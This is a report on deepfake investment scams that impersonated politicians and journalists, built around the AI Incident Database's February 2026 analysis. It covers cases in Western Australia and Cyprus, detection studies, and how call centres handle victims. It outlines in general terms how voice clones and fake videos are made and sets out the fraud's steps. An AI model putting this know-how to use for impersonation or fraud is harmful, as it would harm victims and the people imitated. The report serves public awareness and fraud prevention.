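# Deepfake politicians and journalists in investment scams: the cases in the AI Incident Database's February 2026 analysis

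## The February 2026 analysis and how a fake-endorsement scam works

A fake endorsement is an advertisement or post that falsely shows a well-known person urging the public to buy a product or join an investment scheme. A crude one needs only a stolen photograph and an invented quotation. With AI, scammers can also make the person appear to move and speak.

A *deepfake* is video, image or sound made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. *Voice cloning* uses a recording of a real person to produce new speech in their voice. The fraudster types a script, and software reads it out in the voice of, say, a prime minister. In *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, the researcher Siwei Lyu (2025) judged that synthetic faces, voices and full-body performances had improved far more in 2025 than many experts had expected.

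In February 2026 the use of deepfakes in fraud made international news. Daniel Atherton, lead editor of the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported harms and near-harms involving AI, had written that deepfake fraud was now an ordinary way of doing business. His examples included deepfakes of the Premier of Western Australia, the President of Cyprus and well-known figures in Swedish finance, all appearing to recommend investments.

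### From the advertisement to the money

Most of these scams follow the same steps. Someone browsing a social network or watching a video sees a familiar face recommending an investment, either in a paid advertisement or in what looks like an ordinary post. A link leads to a contact form or a chat group. A scammer posing as an adviser or a fellow investor then persuades the target, by phone or message, to transfer money.

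Scammers use the famous face only in the first step, and what comes next varies. Many victims land on a fake trading platform, a website or app that shows invented profits while the deposits go to the fraudsters. In a case that the AI Incident Database places in mid-2025, fakes of Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, promoted an automated cryptocurrency platform called AUFIRST as a kind of government "tax dividend". The scammers asked for an initial $400 through the fraudulent site.

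Other schemes use real shares. In a pump and dump, fraudsters drive up the price of a share they own by persuading others to buy it, and then sell those buyers their holding. New Zealand's Financial Markets Authority warned of one in August 2025, in a case listed on the AI Incident Database's *Trading platforms* page. Deepfake advertisements of local business leaders on Facebook and Instagram drew people into WhatsApp groups, where organisers urged them to buy cheap foreign shares. Those who lost money then became targets for a "recovery" scam, which exploits the victim's wish to get the money back. In an article archived as the AI Incident Database's *Report 5171*, the president of the Cyprus Consumers Association described victims of faked politician videos who received threats when they demanded an explanation.

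### What the database records

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, according to the database's *Blog*. The idea comes from transport, where authorities keep files on accidents so that others can avoid repeating them, and from computer security, where a shared catalogue numbers each known software flaw. Anyone may submit a case, but one person does a large part of the work. The contributor table on the database's *About* page credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from anonymous submitters and 93 from Khoa Lam, who has also served as a data editor. One person both wrote the February analysis and is named as editor on the records for Western Australia, Cyprus and Sweden.

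*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives a working definition of an *incident* as an event in which an AI system played a part and which allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), in a version dated eight months after the February analysis, keeps that definition and breaks it into questions for the editor. Was there a specific event, rather than a trend or a risk? Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown? Did the system help cause the harm? Did somebody suffer, or narrowly escape, something worse than ordinary inconvenience? Does at least one source support the essentials?

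The hard question for editors is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. For a fake endorsement, that means imagining the same advertisement with a still photograph in place of the talking Premier and guessing whether the same people would have paid. Paeth and colleagues concede that such questions may be impossible to answer. Under the guide, the system need only have played an important part, and a deepfake at the front of a scam easily meets that standard. An entry in the database therefore does not establish that the victims would have kept their money without the deepfake.

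Atherton and McGregor count a scam as an incident once somebody uses the deceptive material against a target, even if nobody loses money. If a bank employee stops the transfer, for example, the scam is a near harm and still counts.

In the database, a *report* is a source document, usually a news article, and an *incident record* is a numbered entry that an editor writes from one or more reports. Further articles about the same event, and any later lawsuit over it, go into the existing record. The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and fills in who allegedly built the AI system, who used it, who was harmed, and which systems were involved. If nobody knows when the harm occurred, the editor may use the date of the first public report.

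The Western Australian entry, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1261*, shows how little evidence an entry can rest on, as its only source is one article from the Australian broadcaster ABC. It lists the makers of the software and the fraudsters as "unknown". The harmed parties are the Premier, the public at several levels, Australian investors and "Truth" (the field also allows broader interests). The entry gives no figure for losses. It is dated Saturday, 8 November 2025. According to the ABC article, which the database keeps as *Report 6350*, a member of the public had alerted the state's consumer watchdog on the Friday. The article doesn't say when the advertisement first ran.

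The record also changes one detail from the article, a small error that readers can catch only by checking the article. Trish Blake, the state's Consumer Protection commissioner, told the ABC that fraudsters need no more than ten seconds of video and voice to fake anybody. The record turns her general remark into a claim about this one video, which "reportedly uses less than 10 seconds of real footage and voice".

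AI Incident Database's *Incident 1256*, on the Swedish frauds, draws on four news reports. According to an editor's note, the entry uses the date of the earliest Swedish-language report because the fraud went on throughout 2025. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1293*, on Cyprus, draws on only one report.

Almost every title in the database contains "purported", "alleged" or "reportedly" as a matter of house style, because the database collects public allegations and its editors do not rule on each one. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to drop the hedge when a company admits an event, or when a court or regulator formally finds a violation. If nobody knows who made a deepfake, there is nobody who can admit to it. A positive result from detection software may also not be enough to state as fact that AI made a video, and editors are to list voice cloning only where the source establishes that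 somebody imitated a particular voice.

So the words "Alleged AI-Generated Deepfake" in the Western Australian title mean that the editor is relying on a news report and has not independently confirmed how the fraudsters made the video. They cast no doubt on the Premier, who never endorsed the scheme.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases have no equivalent of aviation's system for investigating accidents and depend mainly on trade and news media. Critics have complained that such articles contain too little for developers to learn from. Articles about a fraud are likely to omit which tool made the fake, who paid for the advertisement and how many people saw it. Paeth and colleagues accept such gaps as unavoidable and argue that editors should mark what is uncertain and keep recording incidents.

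### The roundup of 2 February 2026

The database's blog publishes a survey of new entries every two or three months. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), posted on 2 February, covers 108 records, numbered 1254 to 1361, that the database added from November 2025 through January 2026. Some of the events happened well before their records were added, including a set of deepfake campaign videos from a 2020 election in Delhi.

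Under his first heading, "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model", Atherton names impersonation for profit as the largest and most repetitive pattern in the batch. He argues that a fake only has to be plausible long enough for someone who notices the video to act on it. Fraudsters can make such fakes cheaply and repeatedly, adjust them according to which ones draw clicks and messages, and use the platforms' own advertising systems to find an audience. He therefore treats deepfakes as the front end of an "industrial fraud stack", a set of reusable parts that leads people from a video to a money transfer.

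This is a well-informed editor's interpretation of his own files, not a measurement. In February, Atherton did not count the scam records in the batch, add up the losses or give an earlier figure to show a rise. He began publishing counts by category in the next survey, the May 2026 *AI Incident Roundup*, where 22 of 109 new records fell under synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud.

Many of the February scams featured business celebrities, especially Elon Musk, or supposed doctors. Judging by the titles in Atherton's list, nine records concern politicians, journalists or news presenters whose likenesses fraudsters used to promote investments.

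| Record | Place | Who the fake showed | Date in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1254 | Thailand | A Thai PBS World news anchor and the head of Miss Universe | 24 June 2025 |
| 1255 | Thailand | Thai PBS World anchors and business figures | 28 August 2025 |
| 1256 | Sweden | The journalist Gabriel Mellqvist and the investor Günter Mårder | 24 October 2025 |
| 1261 | Western Australia | Premier Roger Cook | 8 November 2025 |
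| 1271 | Greece | Finance minister Kyriakos Pierrakakis | 14 November 2025 |
| 1288 | Guernsey | The island's chief minister | 1 August 2025 |
| 1289 | Malta | Prime Minister Robert Abela | 28 July 2025 |
| 1290 | Malta | Ministers, financial experts and news media | 27 October 2025 |
| 1293 | Cyprus | President Nikos Christodoulides | 6 December 2025 |

Only the entries for Western Australia, Greece and Cyprus are dated within the three months the roundup covers. The batch also includes fakes of politicians and broadcasters that weren't promoting anything, such as a fake news bulletin from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that falsely announced Catherine Connolly's withdrawal from the presidential election. Much of the rest is unrelated to fraud, including sexual images of schoolchildren, chatbots that gave bad financial advice, and a school surveillance system that mistook a clarinet for a gun.

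### How a blog post became a "study"

On 6 February, four days after the roundup appeared, The Guardian brought it to a much larger audience with an article by Aisha Down. Pam (2026) reposted the text under its original headline, *Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds*. The headline differed from the analysis in two ways. It used "industrial" to describe the amount of fraud, whereas Atherton had used the word for how the parts of the fraud fit together, and it called a blog post a study. Down's article more accurately called it an analysis, and mentioned more than a dozen examples of impersonation for profit. It also included the views of other researchers, among them Simon Mylius of MIT, who calculated that fraud and manipulation had been the database's largest category in 11 of the past 12 months.

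TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) repeated the label, attributing the finding to a study by the database. Nawrocki (2026), in *Staying on Guard Against the Growing Use of Deepfakes*, a piece for the trade site PaymentsJournal, made a worse mistake by treating the entire batch as deepfakes, reporting "more than a hundred separate deepfake incidents" in three months. The batch also included an incident in which a driverless Waymo car reportedly ran over a cat in San Francisco.

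The Guardian's article also called the Premier of Western Australia "Robert Cook", and the same name appears in the extract on the technology news site Slashdot, *Deepfake Fraud Taking Place On an Industrial Scale, Study Finds*. His correct name, Roger Cook, appears in the ABC's November report and in the database.

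## Western Australia: a fake Premier in a YouTube advertisement

On the morning of Friday 7 November 2025, a member of the public told Consumer Protection WA, the state's consumer watchdog, about a YouTube advertisement. It interrupted other videos and appeared to show Roger Cook, the Premier and head of the state government, recommending an investment. The ABC's article, listed in the AI Incident Database as *Deepfake AI ad featuring WA Premier Roger Cook prompts latest scam warning* (2025), describes a fake Cook talking into the camera from behind a dark wooden desk, apparently in his office.

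"Many have asked why this opportunity wasn't made public earlier," the fake Premier says, explaining that "we" first took the time to make sure it was safe. He then claims that people who put in $400 are earning average returns of around $19,200 in their first month (sums are in Australian dollars unless marked otherwise). According to Lane's article for The West Australian, *Roger Cook ‘very distressed’ to see himself used in AI deepfake video*, the advertisement also carried the words "endorsed by the Government and open to everyone".

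Turning $400 into $19,200 in a month is a 48-fold return, which would require growth of nearly 14% a day. A fund earning 10% a year would take about 41 years to do the same. The scammers behind AUFIRST, who used Anthony Albanese's face earlier in 2025, had also asked for $400, though that doesn't prove that the same people were behind both scams.

The watchdog's staff identified the holder of the domain (the registered web address) and asked for the material to be removed. Late on Friday they published a warning that fraudsters had used AI to mimic the Premier's face and voice to steal money and personal information. On Saturday Cook called the video distressing and said the government does not endorse investment schemes. "If you look closely, you can tell it's fake," he added, but he said he could see why a casual observer would think it legitimate.

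A domain holder can usually close a website but has no control over an advertisement on YouTube. The ABC's article doesn't say whether the holder complied or when the advertisement stopped running. Neither newsroom reported a victim, and no published account traces a loss to this advertisement.

### How such a video is made

Nobody has established which software the fraudsters used to fake Cook, but the general method is well known. They need a voice and a picture, which they can make separately.

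To clone the voice, a fraudster uploads some clear speech from an interview or press conference to a cloning service. The software's makers have already trained it on many other speakers, so the sample only supplies what is particular to one voice, such as its pitch and accent. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people this way with a tool from ElevenLabs, using just two recordings of each person. They note that the company offered such cloning for as little as US$5 a month, and that a magician used it to fake President Biden's voice for calls to New Hampshire voters in January 2024.

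There are several ways to make the picture. Lip-syncing keeps real footage of a person and redraws the mouth to fit the new words, while a face swap puts the person's face on somebody else's body. Other systems turn a sound recording into a moving, talking head. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) lists some that are "zero-shot", which means they need no training on the person they imitate. One of them, the research system VASA-1, was trained on about a million clips of other speakers and lets the user control gaze and emotion. Image-to-video generators can start from one real frame and create everything that follows, including body movement.

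Trish Blake, the Consumer Protection commissioner, told the ABC that a viewer watching slowly could notice that the lips were out of time with the words and the hands looked a bit unusual. Poorly timed lips are to be expected when software fits a picture to separate sound. The hands may be more informative, because simple lip-syncing would not have changed them. Their odd look suggests that the fraudsters generated more than Cook's mouth, but that is a guess from a single remark, and poor video quality could also make hands look strange.

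Official advice often tells people to look for such faults. The NSW Government's *Celebrity deepfake investment scams online*, for instance, lists strange facial movements and mismatched sound as warning signs. Blake pointed out that a pop-up advertisement makes this advice hard to follow. It plays quickly during a show the viewer is trying to watch, it creates urgency, and the viewer can't go back and slow it down.

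The AI Incident Database entry misapplied Blake's figure of ten seconds to this video, and the figure is low even as a general estimate. An earlier post by the commissioner, Consumer Protection WA's *AI scams*, put the requirement at less than a minute of speech and a few photos. Fraudsters imitating a Premier also have little reason to restrict the material they use, because so much footage of him is public.

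### Whether people can still tell

Blake believed it was already virtually impossible to tell real from fake by eye. That is hard to reconcile with the faults she had just described, or with Cook's view that a close look gave the video away. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether people can tell the difference since the start of 2025.

The experiment closest to the fake Premier case is by Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*. They showed volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, muted five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, at an official podium or in a studio. The new fakes came from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, and the researchers added fakes from two other collections that rely mainly on altered faces.

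Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, played clips of public figures, with sound, from sites such as YouTube. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, tested far more people, but used face-swapped videos of strangers from a collection published in 2020. Barrington and colleagues tested voices alone, asking 300 listeners whether each clip was real or AI-generated. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked two groups of 50 the same question about recordings of single sentences.

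The last two columns of the table need to be read together. If people call real clips fake as often as they call fake clips fake, they cannot tell the difference, however many fakes they identify correctly.

| Experiment | People | Material | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | about 118 | New generated videos, muted | 53% | 24% |
| Shykula and colleagues | same group | The most convincing generator only | 25% | 24% |
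| Shykula and colleagues | same group | The two other collections, muted | 70–75% | 25–27% |
| Chen and Goh | 195 | Public figures, with sound | 72% | 21% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 1,901 | Face swaps, about half the group with sound | 50% | 25% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Voice clones | 61% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues | 50 | Voice clones, first group | 42% | 38% |
| Lavan and colleagues | 50 | Voice clones, second group | 30% | 28% |

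Participants called only 24% of the real clips fake, so they must have noticed something in many of the generated ones, and Shykula and colleagues undersell them by describing 53% as barely above chance. Participants caught about three-quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6, but only a quarter of those that LTX 2.3, an open-source model, had animated from a single real frame. They called real clips fake about as often, so for practical purposes the LTX clips were indistinguishable from real ones. Each LTX clip took roughly three minutes to make on one high-end graphics processor.

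Because the clips were muted, viewers could not check for the first fault on Blake's list, lips out of sync with the words. Chen and Goh's participants, who watched well-known people speaking with the sound on, did better and identified 72% of the deepfakes. Those who relied on the look of the face identified 84%, compared with 48% for those who relied on production quality. Participants were as confident in their answers about deepfakes as about real videos, although they got more of the deepfakes wrong.

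Such results depend heavily on the choice of clips. In *DF26*, videos animated from a real frame were mostly harder to catch than videos generated from a text description. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) reports roughly the reverse for scenes from nature, film and history. Its 87 participants caught 79% of the clips animated from an image and 43% of those generated from text. Overall accuracy was 75% among 80 people in *FakeParts* (2025), which used partly altered videos, and 81% among only 24 people in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026).

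Blake's view holds up better for voices. Listeners in Lavan and colleagues' study could barely tell the clones from real people, if at all. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of recordings to another 304 listeners. When a pair contained a real person and that person's clone, listeners took them for the same speaker about 80% of the time. But all these voices belonged to strangers to the listeners, and Western Australians who often hear Cook on the news may be better at recognizing a clone of his voice.

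None of the experiments recreates a pop-up advertisement. Participants in the video tests knew they were looking for fakes, and Shykula and colleagues let them replay each clip up to ten times. Someone waiting for a show to resume is unlikely to be checking for fakes. Most participants in the three main video experiments were also young, whereas in Western Australia people aged 65 and over reported the highest losses in 2025.

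"Impossible" overstated how hard it was to spot an ordinary fake video in November 2025, but it is accurate for the most convincing clips of 2026 and nearly accurate for cloned voices. Viewers can still judge the offer, however convincing the video is. An honest Premier would not promise a 48-fold return in a month, and Blake advised treating every advertisement of this kind as a scam until proven otherwise.

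She also thought people would need further technology to tell the difference, and so far that technology is unreliable. Shykula and colleagues ran nine recent detection programs on their clips. They scored each program on how often it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50%. The best program scored about 70%, and one that had scored 94% on another collection scored 50%. Outdated training explains much of the poor performance. When the researchers retrained the best program on clips from one new generator, it scored at least 93% on clips from three of the four commercial generators. Retraining it on clips from a different generator barely helped.

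### What scams cost Western Australians

WA ScamNet, Consumer Protection's scam-reporting service, publishes the state's scam losses each year. Its *Year in review 2024* reports that 940 people lost $29.1 million, including $19.4 million lost by 76 victims of investment scams. *Year in review 2025* reports that 773 people lost $24.1 million, including $13.7 million lost by 83 victims of investment scams.

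A few very large losses dominate these totals. In 2024 one victim lost more than $10 million, over half of all the money lost to investment scams in the state that year. In 2025 three losses of $6.5 million, $1.2 million and $800,000 made up about 62% of the investment total. A fall in the total from one year to the next may therefore mean only that fewer people lost very large sums, and the number of investment victims in fact rose.

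The $10 million loss began with a fake celebrity endorsement video. According to Consumer Protection WA's *Celebrity fakes and crypto cons drive $30m loss to investment scams* (2025), the victim made a small payment and handed over identity details to set up an account. The scammers built trust with some financial returns and gifts, then aggressively demanded larger and larger sums, in cryptocurrency and by bank transfer, for nonexistent "fees" and "taxes". In the statement, the agency calls the video fake but doesn't say whether the scammers made it with AI.

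WA ScamNet did identify AI in another case, in which a victim lost $200,000 after seeing a celebrity recommend an investment on social media. The victim had checked the company first and found a real overseas business with good reviews, but the scammers had stolen its name and logo for a fake trading platform. The victim gave them remote access to devices and paid in instalments, partly through cryptocurrency machines in local shopping centres. Small withdrawals worked, which made the profits on the screen look real. When larger ones failed, a "recovery agent" who was part of the same fraud offered to get the money back for a fee, which the victim borrowed from family and friends to pay.

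The $400 in the fake Cook's offer is small compared with these losses and looks like only a first payment. But the yearly figures do not measure how much money deepfakes brought in. WA ScamNet has no separate category for them, and its investment total includes people whom scammers approached in other ways, such as through LinkedIn. The total also includes only reported losses.

### The platforms and later warnings

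Blake compared removing the advertisements to "a giant game of whack-a-mole", because new ones appear as soon as her staff get the old ones taken down. Australia's financial markets regulator, ASIC (2026), removed more than 19,400 online scams in the year to June 2026, almost three times as many as the year before.

She wanted the platforms to stop such advertisements before anyone saw them. In her view, they earn huge amounts from advertising, some of it criminal, and have the tools, money and data to do much more. Her agency could warn the public and write to a domain holder. But Google, which owns YouTube and sells its advertising under its own rules, was far better placed to know who had paid for the fake Cook advertisement and how many people had watched it. Neither the ABC nor The West Australian carried a reply from Google. The West Australian did mention that the mining businessman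 Andrew Forrest had earlier taken Facebook's owner, Meta, to court over scam advertisements that used his likeness.

No later deepfake of Cook has come to light. The AI Incident Database's page *Roger Cook* lists only the YouTube advertisement, and ASIC did not name him among the most impersonated Australians for the year to June 2026. Albanese came first on that list, and people reported losing $7.4 million to scams that used the faces of those on it.

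Cook warned the public about fraud again in April 2026, this time about a different kind of scammer, a supposed friend called Helen (The Australia Today, *Premier Cook warns*, 2026). He told people never to take investment advice from an online contact. By November 2026, a year after the fake Premier appeared, the state had a new anti-scam campaign, which a police superintendent promoted on Perth radio (6PR, *‘Don’t trust, verify’*, 2026).

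## Cyprus: a fake President and a fake trading platform

Unlike the Roger Cook deepfake, which has no known victims, a deepfake of Cyprus's President Nikos Christodoulides deceived about 15 people, according to a December 2025 article from the news site in-cyprus, which the AI Incident Database lists as *AI-generated scam videos using Cyprus president and celebrities dupe victims* (2025). The deepfake showed him promoting an investment platform that promised prosperity for all. Two well-known politicians appeared with him: Averof Neophytou, a former leader of the DISY party, and Haris Georgiades, a former finance minister.

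The article puts the losses at between €10,000 and €15,000. It names no source for the figures and leaves unclear whether each person lost that much or all of them together. The total would be roughly €150,000 to €225,000 if each victim lost that amount, while the average loss would be no more than €1,000 if the range covers everybody. The AI Incident Database's summary states, without further evidence, that the victims "each lost" this amount and that "Cypriot authorities" reported the fraud. Cyprus-FAQ's *Cases of deepfake-video fraud are increasing in Cyprus*, which otherwise follows the article closely, adds the same two details.

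The larger total is more plausible, because other Cypriots whose cases became public lost €6,500, more than €40,000 and more than €77,600 to fake investments. The figures may have come from Giorgos Michailidis, Commissioner of the Digital Security Authority. The article quotes him at length but doesn't attribute the figures to him. It also doesn't say where the video ran, which platform it promoted or who the victims were.

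### A campaign that began months earlier

The database dates the incident to 6 December 2025, but scammers had been using the same three politicians since at least the spring. On 7 May the Cyprus Consumers Association published a warning, *ΠΡΟΣΟΧΗ. Επενδυτικά προγράμματα απάτη* (2025) ("Beware: fraudulent investment programmes"). The association had recordings that misused the names of all three, as well as those of the journalist Katerina Agapitou and Sir Stelios Haji-Ioannou, the founder of easyGroup. The schemes appeared on social media, asked for about €250 and showed a table of projected profits. The association named three platforms, SectorCapitals, EasyProfit and FortuixAgent, and asked victims to contact it.

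The association's president, Marios Drousiotis, told the state broadcaster that fourteen people had reported their experiences in a single day. Another in-cyprus article is based on his interview, and the AI Incident Database lists it as *Investment scam uses AI videos of Cyprus politicians to defraud public* (2025). The association had been following the scam since early January and had paid the scammers €250 to see how they worked. Drousiotis noted that the politicians' lips matched the false words, whereas the fake Cook's lips had been poorly timed.

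The fourteen people in the May case and the roughly 15 in the December case may be largely the same, since the videos used the same three faces. But one victim in the May article had lost more than €40,000, far above the December range. The AI Incident Database lists the cases separately, as Incident 1063 for May and Incident 1293 for December, and neither entry mentions the other.

Cypriots had already seen cruder versions. In July 2024, Cyprus Mail (2024) reported that a Facebook page was sending people to a forged copy of the newspaper, which used an invented story about the President's arrest to lure them into an investment scam. By that November, the scammers had a video. Cyprus Mail's *Bank of Cyprus warns of fake AI investment scam* (2024) reported that it showed the bank's chief executive, Panicos Nicolaou, under a BBC logo, and claimed that more than 30,000 Cypriots were each earning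 €15,000 a month, which would total more than €450 million.

The December article lists further fakes from 2025. In March, Haji-Ioannou warned about an advertisement for "easyProfit", which offered returns of up to 96%. The singer Anna Vissi and Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, appeared in similar videos. In August, a Facebook page posing as the newspaper Phileleftheros used the Greek presenter Sakis Tanimanidis to promote an app.

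The government publicly responded to one fake of the President, though apparently not to this one. On 27 June 2025 its spokesman, Konstantinos Letymbiotis, said a video of Christodoulides talking to a state-television journalist was false and AI-generated, according to Cyprus Mail's *Video of presidential interview branded fake by spokesman* (2025). He called it "yet another" such video and said the government was acting with the relevant authorities. The newspaper did not mention an investment offer. No statement from the presidency about the 15 victims has been found.

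### What happens after the click

The Cypriot accounts describe the fraud as victims experienced it, while leaked records from a call centre in Tbilisi, Georgia, show how the same kind of fraud works from the inside. An anonymous source gave the records to the Swedish broadcaster SVT. In March 2025, SVT, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) and about 30 other media outlets published their findings.

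The main story, *Scam empire*, available from the European Press Prize, reports that the call centre took $35.3 million from about 6,200 people between May 2022 and February 2025. That is an average of about $5,700 each. A company called A.K. Group ran the operation. No published account connects it with the Cypriot videos, and its staff worked in German, English, Spanish and Russian, according to Qurium's *Scam Empire FAQ*. (Qurium, a digital-forensics group, took part in the investigation.)

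The files include Annika Gustafson, a retired journalist in northern Sweden who needed expensive dental work. In October 2023 she saw a Facebook advertisement that looked like a news story and claimed that a famous television host had found a way to earn money while sleeping. The published account mentions no deepfake. Gustafson entered her contact details, and a marketing company passed them to A.K. Group as a "lead". Marketers earned a fee for each lead who became a paying client, usually around $1,350 for a Swede.

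A "conversion agent" then phones the target, usually within a day and sometimes within minutes. Qurium's *The Milking*, based on several hundred recorded calls, describes this agent as a friendly junior who works from a script. The agent asks about age, occupation and salary to judge how much the target can pay. One agent quickly dropped a 21-year-old. The target has to upload an identity document and a utility bill, as with a real broker, and then pays a first $250. About one in 14 people who registered got this far. In Cyprus, one platform asked for €250 and another for €150.

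At Swedish rates, the marketer's fee was more than five times the first deposit, so the scammers lost money on a new client unless the client paid again. That is why a second, more skilled agent took over the next day.

This "retention agent" poses as a senior financial adviser and may stay in touch for six months or more. Gustafson's agent called himself Anthony Adams and claimed to be based in Britain. He had a doctored passport with an AI-generated photograph. He persuaded her to install AnyDesk, a legitimate remote-access program, so he could watch her screen and guide her through each payment. New agents had a "whisperer", a senior colleague who listened in and told them what to say.

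The invented profits appear quickly. On their first call, Adams told Gustafson that she had already made $19. She later sent $2,500 for a supposed deal in Tesla shares, and within three days the platform showed $6,288. The scammers had not invested her money in Tesla, whose share price was falling at the time. Victims in Cyprus saw €250 apparently grow to €500 or €600 within days. These fake gains encourage victims to deposit more and make them believe they have a large sum to lose.

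Next the adviser asks for more than the victim can easily afford. A.K. Group's agents urged clients to move up from a beginner's account to a silver, gold or platinum one, which cost €10,000 or more. Adams filled in a loan application for Gustafson on her bank's website. When that failed, he helped her apply elsewhere until a Swedish lender approved a loan worth about €9,000.

Victims usually discover the fraud when they try to withdraw money. Gustafson asked for the €74,000 she thought she had made. She received an official-looking notice that the transaction was suspected of money laundering, and Adams told her she would have to make another large payment to release the money. When she told him she was considering suicide, he encouraged her to borrow from relatives, friends, neighbours or colleagues.

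Other agents also demanded more money before allowing withdrawals, inventing taxes and commissions to justify it. The Cypriot accounts don't mention fees at the withdrawal stage. Drousiotis described excuses and delays, followed by silence. In one case €40,000 had supposedly grown to €195,000, but the victim could not recover the money.

Victims in the leaked records withdrew only about 2% of what they had deposited. Qurium calls the remaining 98% "pure profit", but that doesn't account for the cost of wages, offices and marketers. Small payouts served as bait, as they had for the Western Australian who lost $200,000. OCCRP found that some victims unknowingly sent these payouts to other victims.

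A "recovery department" sometimes makes a last attempt to get money from the victims. Its agents pose as officials who have found the missing money, or as lawyers who want a 10% fee in advance. Qurium judged that this part of the business brought in little, because the victims had run out of money and grown suspicious.

The records show that people did much of the work. A.K. Group employed around 85 people, and Gustafson lost money through months of phone calls that began with a fake news story. A convincing deepfake could bring more people to the form, but the leak contains no published comparison of deepfake advertisements with other advertisements.

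Publicity hurt the operation but did not clearly end it. OC Media reported that Georgian prosecutors seized assets belonging to its managers and agents. But iFact, one of the Georgian outlets in the investigation, found in *The return of the scammers* that A.K. Group had paid a telephone-services company $3,000 in late March 2025, nearly three weeks after the first stories appeared.

### Why officials said citizens had no protection

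Michailidis said in December 2025 that no tools or mechanisms existed to protect people from malicious AI. He was talking mainly about detection. He said people could look for odd hands and fingers, but that this was already difficult and would get harder, and that even experts lacked tools to spot fakes. Detection programs do exist, but they are unreliable. He also doubted that the labels the European Union was discussing for AI-generated content would help much, since a fraudster would leave them off.

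His advice was to check, and to "call back to make sure". That works against a cloned relative, but it is little use against a fake President because few viewers can telephone the President. An earlier police warning, which Cyprus-FAQ reported in *Cyprus Police Warn of Social Media Scams Involving Celebrities*, gave more useful advice, which was to invest only through licensed institutions or trusted advisers. Investors still need to contact the institution independently, because scammers also steal the names of real firms.

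The MP Christos Christofidis had proposed making it a crime to use people in AI material without their consent, to close what he saw as a gap in the law. Cyprus recognised no general right to one's own image, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*. A person whose face scammers had used could rely on data-protection law or sue over a breach of constitutional rights, but had no claim specifically for the misuse of their image.

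In March 2026, Parliament amended the copyright law to ban making a deepfake of a person's face, voice or behaviour available to the public without that person's express consent. The person depicted can seek damages and an injunction, and the amendment adds criminal penalties. Its preamble lists fraud and impersonation among the reasons for the change.

This gives Christodoulides a claim of his own but does little for the people who paid, because the new right belongs to the person imitated. Enforcing it also requires finding the offender, and copyright law is unlikely to deter scammers who already risked prosecution for fraud.

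Even the police's Economic Crime Unit had difficulty tracing the people behind the videos, according to the May article. That month the Cypriot MEP Costas Mavrides wrote to the European Commission after complaints from the consumers' association. The association published his press release as *Παρέμβαση Κώστα Μαυρίδη προς την Ευρωπαϊκή Επιτροπή* (2025) ("Costas Mavrides's appeal to the European Commission"). He said the culprits often act from outside the country and disappear afterwards, and accused other competent bodies of doing nothing. He asked for cross-border cooperation, more uniform laws and a public information campaign.

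Banks face a different difficulty, because the customer makes the payment. When Gustafson tried to send money through Wise, an online financial company, the transfer failed. Adams then told her to wire it from her bank to an obscure cryptocurrency exchange. He coached her to deny, if asked, that she had help or was using AnyDesk, but apparently nobody asked. OCCRP reported that the call centres also steered victims towards digital banks they expected to be less strict about fraud.

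In a simpler Cypriot case from September 2025, a 71-year-old woman clicked on an advertisement for a supposed "state investment platform" and sent €6,500 in two payments to a bank account the fraudsters gave her. SigmaLive's *71-year-old woman loses €6,500 to fake platform* mentions no intervention by a bank. Whether a bank must refund such a payment depends on European Union rules.

### The €700 million police operation

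On 4 December 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced action against a much larger network, which authorities believed had laundered more than €700 million. The group ran numerous fake cryptocurrency platforms, and its call centres pressed thousands of victims to invest, according to *Europe Busts EUR 700 Million Crypto Fraud Network* (Shome, 2025). The investigation began with a single fraudulent platform.

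In the first phase, on 27 October, police carried out raids in Cyprus, Germany and Spain at the request of French and Belgian authorities. They arrested nine people and seized bank accounts, cash, cryptocurrency and expensive watches. Shome doesn't say how many of the arrests were in Cyprus.

On 25 and 26 November the authorities targeted the people behind the scam's marketing, which used fake advertisements with photographs and deepfake videos of celebrities and politicians. Officers searched companies and suspects in Belgium, Bulgaria, Germany and Israel. Shome reports no arrests in this second phase, so the nine people in custody may not have been the ones who ran the advertisements.

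Nothing found so far links this network to the fake President, although Europol's announcement came only two days before the date on the Cypriot record. The raids in Cyprus don't establish a connection either, because Qurium found that call centres tend to avoid victims in the country where they operate. The second, larger operation in the leaked files, which took in about $240 million, had an office in Limassol, Cyprus, but most of its clients lived in Canada, Spain, Australia, Britain and South Africa.

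### Cyprus during 2026

The Cyprus Securities and Exchange Commission (CySEC), which supervises investment firms, responded mostly by educating the public. It had issued a guide to digital finance in November 2025. Its chair, George Theocharides, acknowledged the limits of the agency's power in Finance Magnates' interview *Honestly, No Matter What We Do, Scammers Will Find New Ways*. In October 2026, CySEC stepped up its efforts against AI-generated investment fraud and continued its financial lessons in schools, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus regulator steps up campaign against digital investment fraud* (2026).

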